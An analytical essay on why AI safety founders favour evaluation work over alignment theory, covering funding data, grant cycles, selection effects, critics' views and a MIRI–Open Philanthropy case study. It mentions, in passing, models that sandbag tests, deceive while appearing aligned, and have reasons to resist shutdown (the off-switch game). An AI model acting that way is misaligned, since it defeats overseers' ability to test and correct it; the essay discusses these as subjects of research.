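# Legibility and Short Feedback Loops as Reasons AI Safety Founders Choose Evaluation Work

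## What the argument claims and what would count for or against it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which asks how to build systems that reliably do what people intend. Since the mid-2010s, donors have funded a growing number of small independent organizations in the field. Many of the newer ones test AI models, and few do conceptual or mathematical research on alignment. A common explanation is that test results are concrete, quick to publish and easy to show to a funder or a government, whereas a theorist may have nothing to show when the grant runs out.

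Arb Research gathered about 800 links for its review of technical AI safety in the year to November 2025. It estimated that the field was growing around 20% a year, and it gave evaluations their own top-level section because there were so many. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 183 papers under twelve kinds of evaluation and 65 outputs under its nine theory agendas, with some double counting. The compilers acknowledge that they mostly capture legible work, meaning work that someone can already write a paper on, so their count probably understates theory.

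### Evaluations and theory work

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities). Testers write a set of tasks, give the model the tools the tasks require, run it many times and score the results. A capability evaluation might measure the longest computer task the model can finish without help. A propensity evaluation might check whether the model deceives its users or sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly when it notices a test.

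The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* is a public overview with findings for each domain, accompanied by a longer technical report. The institutes were third-party evaluators, organizations that test a developer's models from outside the developer.

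Theory work is conceptual or mathematical research on alignment that does not rely mainly on experiments with current models. One example is research on the shutdown problem. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Theorists ask what would remove that reason, and one answer comes from a small model called the off-switch game.

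A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the probability-weighted average of the possible values. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the human decide. If the human knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, proposing is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then acting is worth 1, switching off 0, and proposing 7. A robot that wants what the human wants, but is unsure what that is, therefore does best to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

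Anyone with school algebra can check that argument, but it is much harder to settle whether it applies to a real AI system. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot does better to act once e passes about 0.46. It is also not obvious that a language model contains anything corresponding to the robot's uncertainty about U. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, both in the 2025 list from Arb Research, address assumptions of this sort.

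Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, fits neither group. It relies on experiments, as evaluation does, but it may take a long time to improve safety.

### What a founder needs in the first two years

A founder needs money, staff and something to show. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organization Apollo Research, warned that a new organization may lack funding and that too few talented people may be available to join early. The team described in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026) sought money first. It applied for a grant from the UK AI Security Institute (the later name of the UK body that tested o1), promising to hire researchers who would collaborate with the institute's own alignment team. It started hiring once the institute had approved the grant,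 and it asked Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to pay for more computing power.

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it has. A grant cycle is the period, often six months to two years, after which a funder decides whether to renew support. A team with $600,000 that spends $50,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. If the funder needs three months to decide on a renewal, the founder has to apply in month nine, and hiring may well have used up the first two or three months, so "something to show" means something a new team can produce in about six months.

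### The argument in steps

1. *Evaluations yield concrete outputs.* A contributor to the forum thread *&lt;standup_comedian&gt; What’s the deal with evals &lt;/standup_comedian&gt;* (2025) speculated that funders like evaluations because they can point to a concrete thing they paid for, while theoretical research has a high chance of leaving nothing tangible. This was explicitly a guess about funders' psychology.

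2. *The outputs appear within a grant cycle.* The model under test already exists, so a small team can often write tasks, run them and publish within months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, concedes that fundamental research in any field often takes years or even decades to yield usable techniques.

3. *Outsiders can judge them.* Legibility is how easily someone outside the work can see what the researchers did and judge whether it is good. It matters more when few people do the judging. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars, most of it waiting on a tiny number of advisers able to vet projects.

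4. *Money and invitations follow.* Funders renew the grant, AI companies offer access to models, and governments ask for advice.

5. *Founders choose evaluations, or survive by doing them.* These are different mechanisms. In the first, a founder weighs the options and picks evaluations because the results will come quickly. The second is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because some projects survive review and others do not, even if nobody changes their mind. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues for the second in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024).

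The fourth step has the most direct evidence. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by topic, mostly from their titles. Of the $28 million in technical safety grants made so far that year, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for everything else had fallen from about $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. But most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, which the funder issued before it saw any results. The figures therefore show that the funder wanted evaluations, but not whether it wanted them because they are easy to judge or because it thought the world needed them. The analysis is also from 2024, and by 2025 the funder's technical safety team was making more than $150 million a year in grants, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice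 from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers.

The 2025 call is better evidence on legibility, because Open Philanthropy explained how it chose. It offered about $40 million over five months, including seed money for new organizations, across 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites, including tests of whether protocols for containing a misaligned AI hold up. It set a high bar for three areas: conceptual work on AI risk, new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and more transparent model architectures. Open Philanthropy wrote that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", which fits the third step well. But the high bar did not cover theory as such. The call also welcomed theoretical work on why models generalize as they do, and one starred topic was estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to observe by sampling, which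 has a large mathematical component.

### Three meanings of a short feedback loop

People who favour empirical work often say that it has short feedback loops. This can refer to the time until researchers have something to show (time to publication), learn that an idea is wrong (time to correction), or learn whether the work made AI safer (time to known benefit).

An evaluation can be published quickly even if its mistakes take a long time to discover. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw it out, or that the model was sandbagging, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. In mathematics the reverse can happen, since a counterexample may disprove a conjecture in an afternoon while a theorem worth publishing takes two years. A theorist who discards ten bad ideas in a year has had plenty of feedback but still has no results to report to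 the funder.

Almost everyone in the field, including evaluators, waits a long time to learn whether their work has helped. A test makes AI safer only if somebody acts on the result, as when a company delays a release or a legislature writes a rule. An outsider then has to work out what would have happened without the test. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI wrote that, as far as they knew, no company had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model because of an outside evaluation. A commenter replied that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, and listed the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws now in place. If both are right, the benefit comes through legislation and would be unlikely to appear in a grant report written after twelve months.

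Open Philanthropy acknowledged this gap in a 2025 call for better capability evaluations. It wrote that such evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play, partly because third-party evaluators already had too little access to the models. The computer scientist Wei Dai raises a different doubt in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He uses "legible" to describe problems, while the third step uses it to describe work. He argues that company leaders and officials are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can easily see that a problem is unsolved, so extra effort on that problem mostly speeds up the deployment of dangerous systems. If he is right, the work that is easiest to show could be among the least useful. But his argument assumes that leaders hold back when they see an unsolved problem, and the ControlAI adviser's complaint gives some reason to doubt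 that.

The argument about founders needs only the first quantity, time to publication, because that determines whether a founder has results to show within a grant cycle. Defenders of evaluation often appeal to the second, saying that experiments help researchers catch their mistakes. That may be a good reason to prefer experiments, but it concerns finding the truth, and a founder could act on it without having a funder to satisfy.

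### Why theory work is harder to judge

In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Some domains have a single number to improve, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, researchers have no such number but can run experiments, test predictions and check formal proofs. In conceptual research, where he includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they can only think and argue, and nobody gets to see the answer at the end.

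Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science. He counts as conceptual research proposals that nobody can test yet, accounts of how AI might cause catastrophe, and attempts to make ideas such as agency precise. His evidence that people judge conceptual research badly is that experts in these areas keep disagreeing in a way that physicists mostly do not. This is an impression of the historical record, not a measurement, though he notes that people also disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

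His line does not neatly separate theory work from evaluation. Mathematical theory is partly checkable, since a referee can verify a proof. But as a commenter noted in the forum thread *Alignment is almost exactly opposite of abstract math?*, a paper may contain valid mathematics and still have nothing to do with reality, which is much harder to check. The off-switch game has this problem. Evaluations also have a conceptual part. The score is empirical, but the step from a score to "this model is safe to release" is an argument, and Carlsmith says much the same of safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A funder can check the score without judging that last step.

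Some conceptual research also becomes testable later. Carlsmith puts the early papers on AI debate in this category. Debate is a 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and Carlsmith observes that researchers can now test such ideas because models have become more capable. This is awkward for a founder because the timing depends on general AI progress, and a two-year grant may end long before a theory can be tested.

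### Rival explanations and what each predicts

The simplest rival explanation is that founders choose evaluation work because it has paying customers. Companies and governments need tests, but nobody pays for theoretical results such as a theorem about shutdown. The ControlAI adviser's complaint that evaluators test companies' models for free, using philanthropic and public money, is evidence against this explanation.

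Skills and temperament are another rival explanation. *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* (2025), an essay by a founder active in training safety researchers, claims that the sceptical, risk-averse, theory-focused people most worried about AI catastrophe are seldom the sort who launch companies. The essay describes itself as a set of hot takes and declares a conflict of interest. It also names eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The claim may explain why the field has few founders better than it explains what work founders choose.

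Founders may also believe that evaluations matter most. Arb Research's entry on capability evaluations gives this reason: "You can't regulate without them." Or the funder may hold this belief, as the call for benchmarks behind the 2024 grants suggests, and founders may simply be responding to that call.

Finally, there may be too few good theory agendas to build an organization on. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) takes this view of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), expressing doubt that mathematical proofs would align systems whose progress had been almost wholly empirical, and excitement about ARC's evaluations. *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* argues that promising agendas are plentiful, but most of those it lists are empirical. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) reports for Coefficient Giving that funders receive no promising applications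 for most of the activities they would like to support. His first examples are policy work in neglected countries and better written specifications of how models should behave, so the shortage extends well beyond theory.

All of these explanations predict many evaluation organizations and few theory ones, and several may be true at once, so counting organizations cannot distinguish them. To do that, we can look at the order of events and at cases in which only one condition changed.

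| Explanation | What the cases should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders choose quick, legible results | Plans made at the outset cite the need for early results; founders turn to theory when they get long grants | Founders pick evaluations with years of money in hand |
| Only legible projects survive review | Theory groups start about as often, then close or shrink at renewal | Few theory groups ever start, or they close with money left |
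| Paying customers | Evaluators grow with contracts; theory stays rare even after it becomes easy to judge | Evaluators live on donations or refuse payment |
| Skills and temperament | Theorists decline to found organizations when funders offer money; theory thrives in universities and on individual grants | The same people found and run both kinds of work |
| Belief that evaluations matter most | Founders argue for evaluations before any funder asks, and leave when they change their minds | Founders privately rate theory higher and do evaluations anyway |
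| Lack of good theory agendas | Theorists drop their own agendas for lack of progress; a convincing new agenda attracts money without quick results | Agendas that experts respect go unfunded |

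## What founders, funders and critics say about the choice

When founders explain their plans, few say they chose evaluations because the results come quickly and outsiders can follow them, though we would expect some to say so if those were their reasons. Those who mention speed or visibility are usually thinking of someone other than a funder.

### Founders' stated reasons

The clearest statement comes from Apollo Research, which launched in London in May 2023 to test AI models for deception, in which a model looks aligned but hides that it is not. The founders argued that better ways of detecting deception would give alignment researchers better feedback loops, provide concrete failures to show lawmakers and the public, and tell AI companies whether their own models were deceptive. They also hoped that demonstrations would shift the burden onto companies to prove their models were safe.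 From the start, the founders wanted their work to be legible to officials and AI developers.

That summer Apollo Research's founders asked for about $600,000 to hire three more people, applying through Manifund, a website on which selected individuals give out charitable money. In *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, they said they meant to show technical results by the end of September and called the agenda "heavily empirical and conceptually straightforward". They used this description to argue that new staff could start easily, because they had plenty of ideas but too few people to run experiments, though a donor could also read it as a promise of quick results.

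Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gave a related reason in a September 2023 essay calling for more safety organizations. In reply to people who wanted to save the field's money for a final push shortly before AI becomes dangerous, he argued that researchers already get relevant feedback from experiments on current systems, and he named evaluations and interpretability as the obvious examples. His argument concerns how soon researchers can correct their mistakes, and he extended it to scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. He was also open to mathematical work, and said he would give $500,000 or more for a year's work on two young agendas, one of them based on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. But his suggested starter grant would have paid a group of up to five people for about a year, which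 is a short time for a theorist to produce results.

In *A starter guide for Evals*, Hobbhahn gave newcomers a simpler reason, that evaluations help the public, companies and lawmakers understand what AI systems can do and so make better decisions. He compared evaluations to testing in a pandemic, which is useful but not sufficient.

He does care about speed. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, he complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and likened three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who was running the theory-focused ARC, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Someone who believes this has a reason to choose fast work even with ten years of guaranteed money,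 so a preference for speed is weak evidence that grant cycles drive the choice.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an evaluation organization that began as a project inside ARC, deliberately chose slow evaluations. In a 2023 talk she contrasted cheap automated benchmarks, which give a number quickly, with evaluations in which many researchers probe a model for many months. Most other groups worked closer to the quick end. Her team wanted to know how to recognize a model that threatened human survival, and she thought this required the slow kind. She conceded that the method was expensive and partly subjective, and that the team could not yet share much of its work. Her choice suggests that she was not looking for quick, legible results.

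A year later, Barnes told Daniel Filan (2024), in episode 34 of his podcast AXRP, that the questions people can write or label quickly tend to be the ones models find easy, so a benchmark designed for speed leaves out the abilities that matter most. The most realistic test might be a task that takes several weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Testers then try to break it into shorter, cheaper tasks that are still connected to the original danger. Harder tasks make each round of improvement slower. Checking that a task is fair can also go wrong. An Anthropic engineer who tried one of METR's tasks spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed, and scored nothing.

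Barnes also thought her group could raise money for large numbers of human workers more easily than academics can, and that academics get much of their credit just for releasing a data set. If so, donors were paying for slower and more careful evaluations than universities reward, which is the opposite of what we would expect if funders were impatient.

A founder could put an evaluation result in a grant report even if a harmless model and a dangerous one that hides the danger would get the same score. Barnes told Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that such an evaluation does little. In 2025 she warned that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, was becoming harder to rule out because some models now reason at length, out of the testers' sight, before they answer.

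All of these statements are public, and several come from people who were raising money or recruiting. A founder who had picked a topic to please a funder would have little reason to say so publicly, so the statements are better evidence of what founders hoped evaluations would achieve than of all their reasons for choosing the work.

### What funders were looking for

Apollo's donors on Manifund also gave their reasons publicly. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 because the agenda was close to the one he would have designed and because he had mentored Hobbhahn. Tristan Hume, who gave the other $200,000 of their joint grant, liked that a group outside a major company could usefully do this research without much computing power. A third supporter, Marcus Abramovitch, praised the team and the choice of problem. He thought Apollo might be able to use more than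 $20 million a year within four years, at a time when donors were struggling to spend large sums productively.

None of them mentioned quick results, but they did value tractability and room to grow. Theory usually has less of both, since a small group stuck on a hard problem can rarely offer a donor a good way to spend $20 million. Abramovitch could judge Apollo's team and plan easily enough. He also bet that Apollo would outperform most grants per dollar within two years, but admitted that it would be very hard to say how to measure that.

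Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, lists improving "societal visibility into AI capabilities and risks" as the first aim in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. A funder with that aim would pay for evaluations even if it found theory just as easy to judge, because it wants the public and governments to see what AI systems can do.

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back. He also wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent, "shovel-ready" ones. There may have been little good work to fund, or some good projects may not have looked ready because they needed a long time to get started. In the second case, theory would be more likely than evaluation to lose out on funding.

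One critic, in an online comment, was much harsher about Open Philanthropy. The critic argued that it funds the kind of progress it can easily assess, neglects the mathematics and philosophy its own plans depend on, and leaves people who would rather do theory in empirical jobs they think do not matter. The critic had recently met two people who had more or less burned out this way. Two people are thin evidence, but they fit the argument, since they valued theory more and did other work because that was where the jobs were. The complaint is more serious because funding is concentrated. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, the organization has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. Even a mild preference could therefore change what many founders try.

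### Wentworth's selection model

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, John Wentworth offers an explanation that does not require anyone to have bad judgement or mixed motives. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a training place or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same months on AI debate, gets some toy results he can show people, feels that he is making progress, and continues with his funders' support.

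If the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of the field will end up working on problems that are easy to make progress on. Wentworth believes Bob has contributed nothing to solving any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives. But he concedes that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones, and that the model does not depend on his being right about this. Wentworth also thinks the field neglects theory, and Paul Christiano similarly writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that it undervalues ambitious theoretical work.

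Alice may have discovered her mistakes sooner than Bob, who could continue for years without finding out that his work was irrelevant.

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest cause but not the only one. His third character, Carol, notices the hardest part of the ELK problem, sees no way to approach it, and within seconds turns to something easier, which she later justifies. A longer grant would not help her. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc, who he says can see where to start, and giving them a community largely separate from the current field. He gives no count of real researchers who resemble Alice, Bob or Carol, and acknowledges that he is speculating about what other people are thinking.

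An invented example shows how much the timing of reviews could matter. Suppose a funder starts 100 evaluation projects and 100 theory projects. In any six months, an evaluation project has an 80% chance of producing something visible and a theory project has a 20% chance, regardless of earlier results. If every project must show a new output at each of three six-monthly reviews, about 51 evaluation projects (100 × 0.8³) and about 1 theory project (100 × 0.2³) survive. If the funder instead reviews once, at 18 months, and accepts anything produced so far, a project fails only if it has produced nothing in the whole 18 months. About 99 evaluation projects (100 × (1 − 0.2³)) and about 49 theory projects (100 × (1 − 0.8³)) then survive.

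| How the funder reviews | Evaluation projects left | Theory projects left |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, new output each time | 51 | 1 |
| Once at 18 months, output from the last six months only | 80 | 20 |
| Once at 18 months, any output so far | 99 | 49 |

The inputs in this example are made up. Nobody changes topic, and projects of the same type are equally good, but the gap between the groups still shrinks from 64:1 to about 2:1 when the funder changes its rules. Most of that comes from reviewing less often, and the rest from giving credit for earlier results. However, the other two rules each pay for 600 half-years of work, about 63% more than the 368 under the first rule.

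Real funders read proposals, know the applicants and tolerate periods without results, so the true effect is probably smaller than in the example. Comparisons of long and short grants in biology are better evidence of its size. The example also assumes that theory groups start as often as evaluation groups. If few theorists ever found an organization, reviews cannot be the reason theory groups are rare.

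### Replies to the selection model

Several people who commented on Wentworth's essay thought he had the danger backwards. One quoted Conor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, who thinks humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. On this view, Bob's experiments keep him from fooling himself, while a theorist can prove theorem after theorem without any sign that they will be useful.

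The two sides disagreed about how far experiments had tested Wentworth's own theory, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which roughly holds that different minds studying the same world will arrive at similar concepts. A defender cited an experiment in which different models represented unfamiliar data in similar ways. The critic replied that similar representations in today's models might show that the world is easy to summarize, but not that an advanced AI would use those concepts in a form that people could find and redirect.

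Someone else pointed to Darwin and Einstein, who both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another commenter replied that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, but didn't know how many were about science. Such letters could give a theorist feedback long before there is a paper. Famous cases are still a poor guide for funders, because people who spent ten years on a bad idea are usually forgotten. One sympathetic reader acknowledged that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work is illegible for years, and had no solution.

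A second group of commenters argued that work on easy problems can lead to progress on hard ones. One thought Wentworth was making the same mistake about empirical safety work that some language researchers had made about neural networks, which they dismissed for years as shallow pattern-matching. Another recalled that many academics had disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and had hardly noticed the first paper on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size. Wentworth replied that research counts as progress only if it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved. He thought most empirical alignment work failed that test, though interpretability might pass it if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

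Alice's decision to stop is also open to question. One critic argued that the known theoretical objections to ELK and debate do not rule out a messy combination of methods, and that people often give up on an approach at the first apparent hurdle. If Alice did this, she left the field because she was discouraged, and her judgement was no better than Bob's.

Selecting for visible progress also removes work that is going nowhere. In the invented example, suppose that 50 of the 100 theory projects will never produce anything and that the other 50 have a 40% chance of an output in each half-year, so the average is still 20%. Six-monthly reviews then close all 50 dead ends, but also about 47 of the 50 good projects. A single review at 18 months that accepts any output so far also closes all the dead ends, but only about 11 of the good projects. The funder pays for an extra year of each dead end,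 but can filter out hopeless theory without reviewing it every six months.

Longer grants help only if dead ends are recognizable. Wentworth's complaint is mainly about Bob, whose project is a dead end but produces plenty of results, so a longer grant would not reveal the problem.

### Wei Dai and the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's November 2025 argument is about problems that company leaders and officials can easily see, while Wentworth's is about progress that funders can see. Dai connects the two by noting that a problem obscure to leaders is likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and so gets less attention than it deserves. He thinks that solving visible problems mostly hastens dangerous deployment. His highest priority is making obscure problems easy to understand, rather than solving them directly, because people are unlikely to solve a problem, or build the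 solution into a product, while they barely understand it.

This criticism does not apply to all evaluations. A test that first convinces officials that a model can hide its goals makes an obscure problem obvious, which is what Dai wants and close to what Apollo's founders proposed. The work that worries him is more like a technique that lets models pass a test officials already require. He advises organizations to change direction once their problem is widely understood, but he expects institutional momentum to keep them on the same course. An evaluation group with staff, contracts and a reputation in one area would have a lot to lose by following this advice.

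The most common objection was to Dai's assumption that leaders hold back. One commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would lead companies to deploy a system even after someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. This objection is the strongest reply to Dai, though a single contract cannot show how companies or governments would respond to a much more serious danger.

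Others distrusted the form of the argument, which is that people should avoid a good change because someone else will respond badly to it. A commenter thought the usual answer, that good things are good, deserved more weight. Dai replied that people who build more capable AI could say the same. He also described an objection he attributed to Christiano, that solving a visible problem, such as making today's models behave, may teach researchers what they need for the less visible problem of aligning much more capable ones. Dai responded by asking whether some problems are even more obscure, and safer and more valuable to work on. Readers also complained that he had given no examples of obscure problems, and he later published a list.

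### Which evaluations get noticed

The pull towards visible results also exists within evaluation work. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that dramatic findings about what a new model can do (its capabilities) spread much better than findings about what it tends to do (its propensities). A capability result makes a simple, frightening story, while a propensity result is usually a rate. Leicht thinks that news coverage distinguishes at most between "could", "can" and "will", so a headline about something a model does 1% of the time works almost as well as one about something it does 50% of the time. An evaluator who spends months finding out which rate is correct gains almost no extra attention.

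AI companies also stand to benefit from evaluations, because testers who find that a model is worryingly good at planning or hacking also advertise how powerful it is. Companies decide who gets access and which results to feature at launch, and Leicht believes they have used this control to their advantage. He doesn't count headlines or unreported results, so his claim rests on the incentives and a few examples.

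There is also a scientific reason to begin with capabilities. A reader asked Apollo Research whether it would test if models can deceive or if they are inclined to, and pointed out that a tester who does not know whether a model can deceive cannot tell if its honesty is a matter of inclination. The team replied that it would test both. It would first give the model a great deal of help to see whether it could deceive at all, then give less and less help, and only later study which kinds of training make models more deceptive.

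Leicht worries more about what happens to the results. When a model misbehaves under some special condition, worried readers notice the misbehaviour, while sceptics notice the condition. Each alarming result that leads to no action makes the next one easier to ignore. He suggests that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, should attach a clear recommendation on whether to release the model and say whether a finding is about this model or about where the technology is going. He also notes that the same donors often fund both evaluation groups and policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, which opponents can easily attack.

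Leicht argues that companies will pay for narrow tests of the problems that affect their products, but that evaluations of catastrophic risk depend on grants, state contracts and rules requiring developers to use them. If he is right, commercial demand explains why testing businesses exist much better than it explains why people who fear catastrophe set up evaluation groups.

People who are sceptical of evaluations do not necessarily turn to theory. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a ControlAI adviser complains that evaluations have become a "go-to project" for people who want to prevent extinction. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that the safety community should stop pursuing evaluations before each model's release. He would rather see better arrangements for expert oversight, faster work on governance,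 and practical research that companies will use.

### Temperament and training

In *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS attributes the field's shortage of founders only partly to temperament. He also says that the field gives researchers more status and often better pay than founders, and that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations. If temperament were the main cause, theory organizations would be scarce even if funders were willing to wait for results. But some people do both theory and evaluation work. Barnes, for example, tested the debate proposal with human participants at OpenAI before she founded METR.

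A long-standing member of the field objected that the best organizations came from people who had also written a great deal and worked out their own view of the problem. The critic argued that safety organizations lack the market that corrects ordinary start-ups, so their founders need a feedback loop of their own. The critic expected young founders without one to end up selling vaguely safety-related training tasks to the big AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such start-ups from the safety field, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety, though his count does not show how many of the 150 have helped.

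The same exchange contains better evidence for a related explanation, that people learn a style of work before they found anything. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic thought that recent participants understood less about why AI might be dangerous. Kidd disagreed, and attributed the impression to a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. He was confident that participants spend much more time on machine-learning experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than they did three years earlier, and he welcomed the change.

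If other programmes have moved the same way, many future founders now learn the field by running experiments, and an evaluation organisation is the obvious thing for them to start. Funders may have contributed by supporting the mentors, but the narrowing happens long before anyone has to report results on a grant. Kidd thinks the trend may reverse as AI systems take over more of the experimental work, because mentors will then have more use for people who can judge which research is worth doing.

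## MIRI and Open Philanthropy: a funder tries to judge theoretical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a useful test of whether funders will keep supporting theoretical work that produces few visible results. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and was unimpressed, but awarded it $14.6 million in general support between then and 2020. Both organizations published much of their side of the disagreement.

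### What MIRI worked on

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote and held events about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted to describe mathematically how a system should reason about itself and about a world larger than it is.

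Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update*). His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation gets lost, as did the best mathematicians of 1700, but students today can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

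One of MIRI's results concerns uncertainty about mathematics. If nobody has computed some extremely late digit of π, a sensible person would give the claim that it is 7 a probability of one in ten. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so under the usual rules of probability, the claim must have a probability of 0 or 1, as if the reasoner had already finished every possible calculation. MIRI wanted rules that allow the answer of one in ten and still keep a reasoner's beliefs consistent.

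Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, described how two MIRI papers from 2016 each solved part of this problem. "Inductive Coherence" presents a method that respects logic. Because a digit cannot be both 7 and 3, the probabilities the method gives those two claims add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" presents a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it gives a 5 the same probability as a 3, even though nobody has proved that the digits are evenly spread. The simplest ways of doing these two things clashed, but MIRI's researchers then found a single method that does both, which they called logical induction.

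### The 2016 assessment

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection to favor work by newer staff, to see what additional hires might contribute. Four of the results dealt with uncertainty about mathematics, including an unpublished version of logical induction, and the fifth dealt with software that reasons about its own proofs.

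Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC; Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic; Christopher Olah; and Jacob Steinhardt. Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The grantmakers and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

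The outside reviewers estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Their answers, which appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), varied widely. The reviewer of the paper on self-reasoning software thought that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The paper was motivated by programs that update themselves. Such a program should install a new version only after proving that the version is acceptable, but Gödel's theorems prevent a general logical system from proving its own consistency. The paper's method lets a program approve its successors through any fixed number of generations, with a stronger mathematical assumption for each extra one. The reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried this on real self-updating software.

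"Asymptotic Convergence" fared much worse. It is about how to make good forecasts when the correct answers take longer and longer to arrive. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. That reviewer also found gaps in the main proof and called the paper's negative result trivial. If the answer to question *n* arrives only after *e*ⁿ more steps, a forecaster at step 1,000 has seen only six answers and has little idea which forecasting method to trust.

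An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" raised a practical problem with its method, a program that takes a statement and a number *n*. The program's estimates settle down as *n* grows, but its running time grows double-exponentially with *n*. If it took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about four seconds for *n* = 5 and about 585 years for *n* = 6. The reviewer also suspected that anyone acting on an early estimate has no general way to tell how close it is to the final one. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning cannot be computed at all, so even a very slow method was progress.

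The technical advisers cared most about relevance, so they could rate a good paper poorly. One adviser called the self-reasoning paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research. That adviser expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb, so the paper's problem would rarely arise. The other adviser who read it was also sceptical, but rated it about as promising as other safety proposals. Neither disputed the mathematics, and their judgements rested on guesses about what future AI would look like.

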